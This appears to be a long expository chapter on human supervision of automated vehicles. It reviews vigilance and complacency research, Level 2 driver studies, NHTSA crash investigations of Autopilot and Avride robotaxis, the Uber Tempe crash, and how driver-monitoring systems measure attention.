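Even a driver who is watching the hazard may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments in which 106 people drove on a test track with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also been told explicitly about the system's limits. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Ljung Aust's 2020 Volvo Cars presentation, *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, gives the same figures, with 21 drivers crashing and 55 avoiding a crash.

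The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to handle it. With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. People may also be less cautious on a test track, especially if the obstacle is a garbage bag. Still, the experiment shows that a supervisor can fail to intervene even with her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel.

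A driver who trusts the car has a sensible reason to wait. Automation normally slows for hazards by itself, so she can recognise a failure only after the moment when it should have started to brake. Suppose she expects it to brake steadily at a deceleration *b*. If it doesn't, the time left before she must brake at the maximum, *a*, is:

(v/2) × (1/b − 1/a)

At 44 mph with the road grip at Tempe, the supervisor has about 2.2 seconds to respond if she expects the car to brake gently, at 3 m/s². If she expects 5 m/s², she has 0.9 seconds, half the average response time that the model implies for an urgent situation without an alert. An automated car that usually brakes late and hard therefore leaves its supervisor less time to realize when it isn't going to brake.

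Evidence from real roads suggests that drivers do react to this kind of departure from normal braking. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over, then used it to estimate how a person would have slowed during the preceding second of automated driving. The more the car's closing speed relative to the gap ahead exceeded the model's estimate, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. This measure improved predictions only slightly and cannot show what a particular driver expected, but the result is consistent with the idea that drivers intervene once the car has failed to slow as they would have.

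Uber instructed safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait. A safer rule would be to brake when they would have braked if they had been driving. This would lead to more unnecessary takeovers, and each one would end the test before engineers could see what the software was going to do.

### Crashes with a supervisor aboard

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's ride-hailing platform. The agency's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. In every crash, the automated driving system was engaged and a safety driver was in the driver's seat.

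When Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August 2026, it blamed some of these failures on a lack of time. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the ADS could veer or change lanes towards a vehicle alongside with so little warning that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The filing lists 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. NHTSA's opening document lists 16, but it may cover a shorter period, since The Next Web dates those incidents to between December and March.

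Sideways movements can leave very little time to step in. Suppose a supervised car is driving a metre away from the car beside it and starts to drift towards it at a metre per second. The cars touch after one second, before an average supervisor has responded. She also gets less warning than she would with a stopped car ahead, because there is no hazard to see until her own car moves. Even a lit indicator may not help, since she could reasonably assume that the software is waiting for a gap.

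But Avride's explanation does not cover all of the crashes. NHTSA's review of the videos also found cars that failed to brake for slow or stopped vehicles in their path, and cars that hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. A supervisor can often see such hazards several seconds ahead. Inattention or a mistaken belief that the car would brake may explain those crashes better than a lack of time, but NHTSA's document gives no timings to test this.

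The document also doesn't record whether any operator tried to intervene, so it doesn't confirm a claim in press coverage that only one of the crash records mentions an attempt. Even if that claim is correct, operators may have made attempts that the records don't mention.

In early 2026, Avride changed its software to restrict lane changes when it detects a potential conflict, and it finished installing the changes by 27 April. It later began installing a collision warning for operators, which had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August. The warning will help only if it comes early enough. In the side-by-side example, a warning that sounded when the car began to drift would leave the operator just one second before contact.

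Whether a supervisor can intervene in time also depends on where they sit. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat, with no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. Time budgets that assume a driver's foot is above the brake do not apply to these monitors.

Some of Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed while a remote operator was driving. Because a person made the driving mistake, these crashes provide little evidence about whether a supervisor can correct software in time. They also raise the question of whether the monitor on board could have overruled the remote operator. To learn anything about supervision from a Tesla crash, an investigator needs to know who was driving, where the monitor sat and which controls the monitor could reach.

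### Counting the crashes that supervisors prevent

Crash reports show that supervisors sometimes fail to step in in time, but not how often, because the reports omit every case in which a supervisor prevented a crash. Avride's 16 crashes could have come from 20 dangerous situations or from 2,000.

Developers have some of the missing evidence. For its recall, Avride examined its crashes, near misses and records of ADS disengagements. But a takeover does not prove that the supervisor prevented a crash, because the software might have braked a moment later.

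Waymo has used simulation to separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that did not. Its engineers start from the recorded situation at the moment the safety driver took over, then simulate what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened. If the simulated car hits something, they count the takeover as having prevented a collision.

In 2020 Waymo published results for about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with safety drivers. The vehicles had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, and simulations predicted 29 more if the safety drivers had not intervened. These figures don't give a success rate for safety drivers, because the drivers may have been unable to prevent some of the actual contacts, such as being hit from behind.

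The simulations also depend on assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, because the recording no longer shows this once the simulated car does something the real car did not. If the model makes them too alert, it will predict too few collisions. Waymo was also assessing its own software, and outside researchers would need the recordings to check its results.

Engineers can use simulation to estimate what the software would have done without a takeover, so a safety driver can intervene early instead of waiting on a public road to find out. They can also calculate how much of the available time remained at each takeover. A fleet whose supervisors regularly brake with only a few tenths of a second left is close to having crashes, even if it has not yet had one.

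## Evidence that human supervisors stop watching

The best argument for Uber's design assumed that the supervisor would be looking at the road, because time to brake is of little use if she isn't. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events, and most of their results are discouraging. People who try to keep watching miss more of these events as time passes, and people who have learned to trust a machine watch it less, often by choice.

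### Attention fades during a watch

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed more echoes late in a watch. In his clock test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it took a double step, and they had to press a key. The double steps were easy to see for anyone looking at the dial, but during a two-hour watch participants missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

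Psychologists call a decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether it affects people supervising automated cars, who rarely need to act. Participants sat in a simulated automated vehicle for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. By the end they were detecting 30% fewer than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

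In a second experiment, 60 people supervised a simulated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards it could not detect, such as vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions. Electronics360 reports that their accuracy fell by 7% to 21%. The decline was smaller than in the first experiment, but it again developed within a single drive. Greenlee concluded in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers do not stay alert enough to take over and that the problem "gets worse as time passes".

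These participants had no phone to check and no other task to do, and they knew that their job was to look for hazards. They rated the task as demanding and stressful, which argues against the common idea that a supervisor's attention fades because the work is too easy. Sitting still and watching takes effort that is hard to sustain.

Participants may try less hard in a simulator than they would in traffic, which would make the experiments overstate the problem. But an experimenter has to present enough hazards in 40 minutes to measure a detection rate, and real emergencies are much rarer. If it is harder to stay alert for rarer events, this would make the experiments understate the problem.

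### Reliable automation gets less attention

Automation complacency is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the classic experiment on it in 1993. In a simulated flight task, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The researchers made the automation miss some faults, which the participants had to catch.

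For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught only about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task, and they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed.

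Those participants were able to detect the faults but missed them because they had come to expect steady performance and had other work that seemed to need their attention more. A safety driver who only has to watch the road is therefore better placed to notice a problem than one who also has to record events on a tablet, as Uber's did. But a bored supervisor can still find a competing task, such as using her phone.

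The NTSB notes that researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It also notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* applies the same reasoning to drivers, who may not monitor a system as closely as they should when they perceive it as more reliable.

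A driver has sensible reasons to stop watching the road. Each look takes some effort and is useful only if the car is about to make a mistake. If the software fails silently 100 times in 1,000 hours, a safety driver on eight-hour shifts encounters a failure almost every day and is regularly reminded why she is there. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, she works about 125 shifts, or half a year, between failures, and watching the car seems unnecessary all that time.

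This doesn't mean that better software makes a supervised car more dangerous. If the software fails at a rate *f* and the supervisor misses a fraction *m* of the failures, uncorrected failures happen at the rate:

f × m

Suppose the safety driver misses 10% of the worse software's failures and 50% of the better software's (both figures are invented). Uncorrected failures fall from 10 to 0.5 per 1,000 hours, so the car and driver together are 20 times safer with the better software, even though the driver is five times more likely to miss each failure.

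Developers will underestimate the effect of complacency if they assume that supervisors always miss the same share of failures. A developer that measured a 10% miss rate on its early software and assumed the same rate for the new version would expect one uncorrected failure in 10,000 hours. There would actually be five, because supervisors of the new version would miss 50% of failures.

### What drivers of Level 2 cars do

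Field studies record people on ordinary trips, which avoids the artificiality of a simulator. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied 20 volunteers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Some drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and others drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took their hands off the wheel.

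When the drivers first got the cars, automation made little or no difference to how often they were disengaged, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, those using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at first. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, Reagan said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

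That last figure exaggerates the danger. People rarely let go of the wheel when they are steering, so even a modest amount of hands-free driving produces a large ratio, and letting go is less dangerous when the car steers itself. The change over the month is more worrying, because it suggests that how a supervisor behaves in her first week does not reliably predict how she will behave later.

In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 29 other drivers of the Volvo, whose cars had received different software updates. In all three groups, drivers did more things unrelated to driving while using Pilot Assist than while driving manually. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they were distracted about 30% of the time.

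Two of the groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, whose cars had improved attention reminders, did not, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. Each group had only nine or ten drivers, and Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained the difference.

#### Learning the limits of Autopilot

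In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove 2020 Tesla Model 3s for four weeks. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. The car first showed a visual reminder, then added sounds if the driver did not respond.

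Between the first week and the fourth, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. Reminders that stayed at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. The researchers concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before a reminder escalated.

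Where drivers looked changed less than how often they held the wheel. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by 9 points, but the share they spent looking at the car's display fell by 8. They therefore looked at the road almost as much as before, and mostly changed where they looked when they looked away from it.

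These figures cover only the moments around a reminder, when the system had already detected possible inattention, so they don't measure how often drivers looked away on an average mile. Drivers also differed widely. If a driver ignored the reminders for long enough, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them with the same person. A developer who plans for the average supervisor will underestimate the risk from someone like that.

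#### Where drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), an MIT study, compares drivers' glances before and after 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off on highways for non-urgent reasons. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and looked away for longer. Their most frequent and longest glances were unrelated to driving and went down or to the centre of the dashboard. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 200 feet.

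Morando and colleagues found that drivers didn't compensate for long looks away from the road with long looks back at it. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (2022), which reviews earlier work, reports that the proportion of glances longer than two seconds was 425% higher with Autopilot than in manual driving. An increase of that size would, for example, raise a proportion of 4% to 21%.

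Some of this inattention seems to be a choice rather than a result of fatigue. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, and they looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more. A vigilance decrement takes time to develop, so it can't explain a change that starts when the driver turns the system on. These owners had probably already learned what they could get away with, which the new drivers in the month-long trials were still learning.

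### Whether drivers who look away miss hazards

Drivers might be looking away only when the road is empty. People do this when they drive manually, and Alberto Morando shows in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* that drivers adjust their glances closely to the situation, including whether they are following another car and whether it is dark. Owners tend to turn on Level 2 systems on easy stretches of highway, so the road, rather than the automation, may explain some of the extra looking away.

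*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 MIT study, concluded that drivers using Autopilot maintained "functional vigilance", staying alert when they needed to. It examined 18,928 occasions when drivers stopped using Autopilot and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases, responded promptly in 4.5%, and never responded late or missed the problem. The remaining 4.9% fell into none of these groups.

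The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* objected that the MIT study fell well short of showing that the safety concerns were unfounded. The way the researchers chose their cases supports that objection. They started from moments when Autopilot was switched off, but a driver who never notices a hazard has no reason to switch it off, so the sample misses her lapse if nothing happens.

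The distance is also too short to rule out rare lapses. Drivers in the study covered about 323,000 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) with Autopilot. Even if they truly missed nothing dangerous, the rate of dangerous misses could still be as high as one in 37,500 miles, by the same 95% rule that applies to false stops. That is more than 2,600 misses per 100 million miles.

So the results are compatible with the glance studies. Most drivers probably choose reasonably safe moments to look away, but a few bad choices are enough to cause crashes.

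#### People who have been told to watch

Automation frees drivers from attending to steering and speed, which could improve their awareness of their surroundings. In a 2014 review, Joost de Winter, Riender Happee, Marieke Martens and Neville Stanton found that people using automation can be more aware than manual drivers if they are motivated or instructed to look for things, but become less aware than manual drivers when they take up other tasks.

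This is the strongest evidence in favour of safety drivers, who are paid to follow that instruction. It also matches Parasuraman's experiment, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. But Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, cites 2022 research by Greenlee and colleagues as evidence that vigilance problems are worse in an automated vehicle than in a conventional one. An instructed supervisor may therefore start a shift more aware than a manual driver but finish it less aware.

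#### Who takes part in the studies

Self-selection makes the findings less certain and could bias them in either direction. In a survey for his University of Waterloo thesis, Murat Dikmen found that Tesla owners were early adopters who had high trust in the system and were comfortable dealing with its failures. Their trust could make them watch less than other drivers, although their familiarity with the system's failures could also make them better at choosing when to watch.

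The trials that lent cars to volunteers avoid the bias of studying only people who bought the technology, but 12 of the 14 drivers in the Tesla trial were men. All the drivers in these trials also had cameras in the car. People who know that researchers are filming them probably behave at least as well as usual, so the filming is unlikely to have caused their inattention.

### What NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes

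Crash investigations cover cases that a study of a few dozen drivers is likely to miss. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. That total counts allegations of use, not crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA set aside 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the facts were unclear.

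NHTSA's closing summary lists 467 relevant crashes, which matches the sum of three groups in the review. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have accidentally turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. In most of the steering cases that the agency studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds, before the driver realized she was steering.

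All 14 deaths among the 467 crashes happened in the frontal collisions. For 109 of those collisions, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car travelling at 70 mph and braking at 8 m/s² has to start braking about two seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. A driver who can see the vehicle for five seconds therefore has three seconds to react, which is well over the average response time in urgent situations. An attentive driver would normally have had time to stop in over half of these crashes. In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds before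 he hit it.

NHTSA also had records of how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered within that last second.

According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA had found earlier in its investigation that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required to show they were paying attention, but took no action to avoid the crash. In crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the stopped emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

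The agency inferred from the late responses that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, which is probably right for most of them. But a late response does not prove that a driver was looking away. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews extensive evidence that people can look directly at something and fail to notice it. Other drivers notice the hazard but wait for the car to brake, as more than a quarter did in the test-track experiments with a stationary car or garbage bag.

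The review shows that drivers can fail to respond to a visible hazard for much longer than the few seconds that simulator studies of takeover times would suggest. It does not show how often Autopilot drivers stop watching, because it includes only crashes and so leaves out every driver who looked up in time. Manual drivers also run into visible obstacles, but the review has no matching group of them for comparison.

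### Newer systems

Most of this evidence comes from older technology. The Volvos were from 2017, and the Model 3s ran software from 2021 and 2022 that monitored the driver by checking for force on the steering wheel, without using the cabin camera. Many newer systems, like Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving and monitor the driver with a camera.

Direct evidence on these systems is still limited. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 drivers of cars with hands-free systems. In a related paper (2023), they found that when the automation handed back control, drivers looked at the road for shorter periods and moved their eyes repeatedly between the road and the instrument display, apparently to find out what the car was doing. Working this out leaves a driver with less attention for the hazard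 that may have caused the handover.

In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulator. Participants had no phone, game or other task, but in automated mode they looked at the car's tablet display for long periods, while in manual mode they kept looking at the road. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which drivers looked at the road 41% of the time in automated driving, compared with 75% in manual driving. These results need caution because Cai and colleagues simulated a Level 3 car, which does not require the driver to watch the road. They are still a reasonable guide to where Level 2 drivers will look if nothing keeps their attention on the road.

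Newer systems handle more situations, which should make drivers more complacent and less watchful. Cameras that detect when drivers look away counteract this. The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show that cameras do not always keep drivers attentive, but two crashes are not evidence of how the average driver behaves. Better monitoring should help, but there is little reason yet to think that it has solved the problem.

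### Safety drivers

Safety drivers differ from owners in ways that should make them more attentive. They are trained, watching is their job, and they can be fired for using a phone. They also supervise prototypes, which fail more often than finished products and so remind them more often to stay alert. But they watch for whole shifts, often on the same few streets, and have no journey of their own to care about. Visual Expert argues that complacency increases with the level of automation, which would put people who supervise an ADS at greater risk than Level 2 drivers.

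Data on how people behave while supervising test vehicles are scarce, because the companies own the recordings. In 2012 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, lent prototypes to employees who did not work on the project, for use on highways. The employees promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. Google later described one who turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat, because his phone needed charging. In 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that the recordings had also shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones.

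Google gave up on selling a system that needed a human supervisor and focused on cars that didn't need one. The company published anecdotes but no rates, so outsiders can't tell how many volunteers stopped watching or how soon. The volunteers were also commuters, more like Level 2 owners than professional safety drivers. Still, some of them stopped watching even though they had promised to watch and their employer would see the camera footage.

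In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 professional safety drivers about how they cope with defective software and adjust their view of what it can do. A driver who knows where her car tends to fail can concentrate on those places, which is an efficient way to supervise a familiar prototype but less useful when the software fails somewhere new. Interviews can't measure how often drivers look away, since people don't notice most of their own lapses and have good reason to keep quiet about deliberate ones.

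The driver who hit Elaine Herzberg was clearly not the only Uber safety driver to use a phone. Uber's disciplinary records show that between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its rule against using phones. The true number was probably higher, because Uber usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe at the time of the crash, but the violation rate can't be calculated without knowing how many drivers it checked.

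### The driver in Tempe

The camera facing the driver recorded her for the whole trip, and NTSB investigators analysed where she looked during the 39 minutes the car spent on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34% of the time it was moving, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

The safety driver's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap of the route, on the same part of Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg 23.5 minutes later. In the last three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds.

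The safety driver's final glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, which was not unusual for her on that trip. It happened to cover almost all of the time she had to stop the car. If she had looked up after 2 seconds, she would still have had about 2.7 seconds before she needed to brake.

The driver told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the camera showed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it low in the centre console, and the tablet recorded no input from her after she re-engaged the ADS, 19 minutes before the crash. Streaming service data showed that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The phone was out of the camera's view in the console, so no footage shows her watching the programme, but the NTSB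 concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

#### Distraction or complacency

The NTSB called the safety driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In the same report, it described her 26.5-second look down as a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different explanations of what went wrong.

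A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for this driver's inattention, because it builds up over time in people who are trying to watch. She was almost two and a half hours into her shift but had spent only about 45 minutes of it at the wheel, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. The programme began playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had chosen to play it before the trip began, when she had not yet had anything to tire of watching.

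Complacency explains more, because it can include a choice. Since her training, the driver had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. The software was far from reliable in general, but it had presumably handled nearly everything on those trips. When it disengaged earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, it alerted her. Experiences like that could teach a driver to expect a timely alert whenever she needs to take over, but she got no timely alert about Herzberg.

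Automation also made her behaviour possible. Almost nobody can look down for 26.5 seconds while steering a car along a city street, because the car would leave its lane long before then. A manual driver who tries to watch television gets immediate reminders to stop, but in an automated car the same driver may get none until the software makes a serious mistake.

It is less clear that her behaviour was typical. Drivers in the Tesla trial spent on average 11% of the time around attention reminders looking down or over their shoulders, and another 16% looking at the car's display. The Uber driver looked away more, 34% of the time, but the comparison is loose because the Tesla figures cover only short periods and include glances at information about the drive. Her behaviour resembles the phone use that researchers have repeatedly recorded in Level 2 cars, but playing a television programme for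 an entire trip goes well beyond what those studies describe as normal.

She does not seem to have been an obviously unsuitable employee either. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The award may reflect Uber's poor oversight more than her driving, because investigators found no sign that the company had ever reviewed her recordings.

The NTSB was right that Uber could have predicted this behaviour, which was the most important point for the company. Uber had ample warning from decades of research that some of its drivers would stop watching, and a company can prepare for predictable behaviour even when it breaks the rules. But the NTSB's phrase "typical effect" is too strong for what this driver did, because the distraction was deliberate, even if complacency probably made it feel safe.

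Breaks and shorter shifts help a driver who is trying to watch but cannot keep it up. They do little about a driver who starts a television programme before leaving the depot, and a real chance of being caught is more likely to change that driver's behaviour. Uber could have found out which problem was more common among its drivers, because it had cameras in its cars and 50,000 trips to sample on this route alone.

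## How a supervisor's attention is measured

On the night of the Tempe crash, a camera in Uber's car recorded the safety driver looking down 23 times in three minutes. Nothing in the car analysed the video, so nobody could act on it until afterwards. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate, during the drive, whether the person in the driver's seat is attentive, and warns them if they are not. Most of these systems track where the person is looking, which is much easier to measure than what they have noticed.

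### From a camera image to a warning

A typical system uses an infrared camera that faces the driver and works in the dark. Software finds the driver's face in each image and locates fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. It uses the positions of these points to calculate the head's yaw (rotation left or right), pitch (tilt up or down) and roll (tilt towards a shoulder).

The direction of the head is only a rough guide to the direction of the eyes. *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles from Eye-Tracking Data* (2024) reviews research that compares "owl" movements, in which the head turns a long way, with "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. Adding eye data barely improves the estimate of where a driver is looking during owl movements, but improves it a lot during lizard movements. A system that tracks only the head can therefore classify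 a safety driver as attentive while she reads a phone in her lap without lowering her head.

Some systems use several cameras. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines three in a simulator built around a real Jaguar cabin. One estimates head direction, one locates the driver's hands from over the shoulder, and one films the body from the side to detect a slumped posture or a handheld device.

The software then matches the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the mirrors or her lap, and classifies it as on or off the road. Classification is hardest where zones meet, as when the Philadelphia driver apparently held a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

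The software then adds up how long the driver's eyes have been off the road, but misread images can disrupt the count. Suppose the software processes 25 images a second and should warn the driver after she has looked down for 3.5 seconds, or about 88 images in a row. If it misreads 1% of those images as "on the road", at random, and restarts its count each time, it will warn her on time in only about 41% of such glances. A good system therefore keeps counting through very brief "on the road" readings.

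When the total reaches a limit, the system warns the driver, usually with a light or message and then a sound or vibration.

### Four measures of visual attention

The simplest measure is the share of time off the road:

share off road = time looking away ÷ total time

The Tempe driver was looking away from the road for 34% of the time the car was moving. This share is useful for comparing drivers or shifts, but it doesn't show how the time was divided. A driver who looks away for 12 seconds in a minute has a share of 20% whether she takes twelve one-second glances or a single 12-second glance, although the single long glance is far more dangerous.

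The longest glance captures that difference. If a driver's off-road glances last d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ seconds, it is:

longest glance = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

This measure misses a driver who looks down again and again, with only a flick of the eyes to the road in between.

PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure", measures drowsiness:

PERCLOS = time with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ total time

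A driver who blinks 15 times a minute, with her eyes mostly closed for a tenth of a second each time, has a PERCLOS of 2.5%. If she also dozes for 6 seconds during that minute, it rises to 12.5%. Because PERCLOS averages over a minute or more, it detects growing sleepiness better than a sudden lapse. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the driver was awake and watching a screen.

AttenD, an algorithm that Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed in Sweden, combines the length of glances with their frequency. It gives the driver a buffer, *b*, of up to 2 seconds. The buffer drains while she looks away and refills while she watches the road:

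looking away: b(t + Δt) = b(t) − Δt

watching the road: b(t + Δt) = min(2, b(t) + Δt)

The system warns the driver when the buffer, *b*, reaches zero. The buffer starts to refill a tenth of a second after the driver looks back at the road, because the eyes need a moment to settle. The driver may look at a mirror or the speedometer for a second before the buffer starts to drain.

Suppose a driver repeatedly glances down for one second and then watches the road for half a second. Each glance down takes 1 second from the buffer, and each look up restores 0.4 seconds. The buffer runs out during the third glance down, although no glance lasts longer than a second.

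AttenD would have treated the San Antonio crash differently from Ford's software, which restarted its five-second count after the driver glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds. His recorded glances at the road in the last 5 seconds before impact total at most 0.4 seconds. Even with a full buffer at the start of those 5 seconds, AttenD would have warned him at least 2.2 seconds before impact, when the buffer ran out. At nearly 75 mph, he had to brake about 1.9 seconds before impact to stop in time, so this warning alone might have come too late to prevent the crash, but early enough for him to slow down. If he looked at the road for a full second, as the NTSB suggests elsewhere, the warning could have come as late as a second before impact.

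### Measuring attention without watching the eyes

Many Level 2 cars have used steering wheel sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. A torque sensor detects the small turning force of the driver's hands, and a touch sensor detects contact even without that force. Both are cheap and work in any light, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. NHTSA found that many Autopilot drivers had their hands on the wheel before a crash and did nothing to avoid it.

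Wheel sensors work even less well for safety drivers. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering above the wheel, so a touch sensor would have registered a driver who followed this procedure as absent.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a system that measures the driver's physiological reactions with eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch that records heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these measurements and the car's own data to predict whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how long she would need and how well she would then drive. Its reported accuracy is 96%, 93% and 83% respectively.

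Those figures concern requests to take over, so they don't show how well DeepTake would predict whether a safety driver notices a hazard when the car gives no alert. Physiological signals also vary between people and can change for reasons unrelated to the road. An employer could still require its safety drivers to wear such sensors, but few car owners would wear special glasses to drive.

A probe tests the driver's attention directly. In a detection response task, a small light or vibration prompts the driver every few seconds to press a button. Slow or missing responses suggest that she is occupied with something else. A company could instead ask safety drivers to name hazards aloud and compare what they say with the objects the car detected. Either method can reveal that a driver's mind is wandering even when her eyes are open, but it also gives her a second task. She may learn to answer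 the probe promptly while paying little attention to the road.

Staged failures are the test that most closely resembles the job. A trainer makes the car ignore an obstacle on a closed course and records whether the driver brakes, as researchers did in the test-track experiments that used a stationary car or a garbage bag as the obstacle. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

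The drawback is that a developer needs many tests. If a safety driver catches all 20 staged failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than about 15% of such failures. Frequent tests also remind her that the car can fail, which may help her stay alert but makes the results a poor guide to her attention on an ordinary shift.

### A classifier built for safety drivers

Most research on driver monitoring concerns people who drive or own the car. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at the University of Sydney to monitor people who supervise automated vehicles. The system compares the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to estimate how many of them the driver has looked at.

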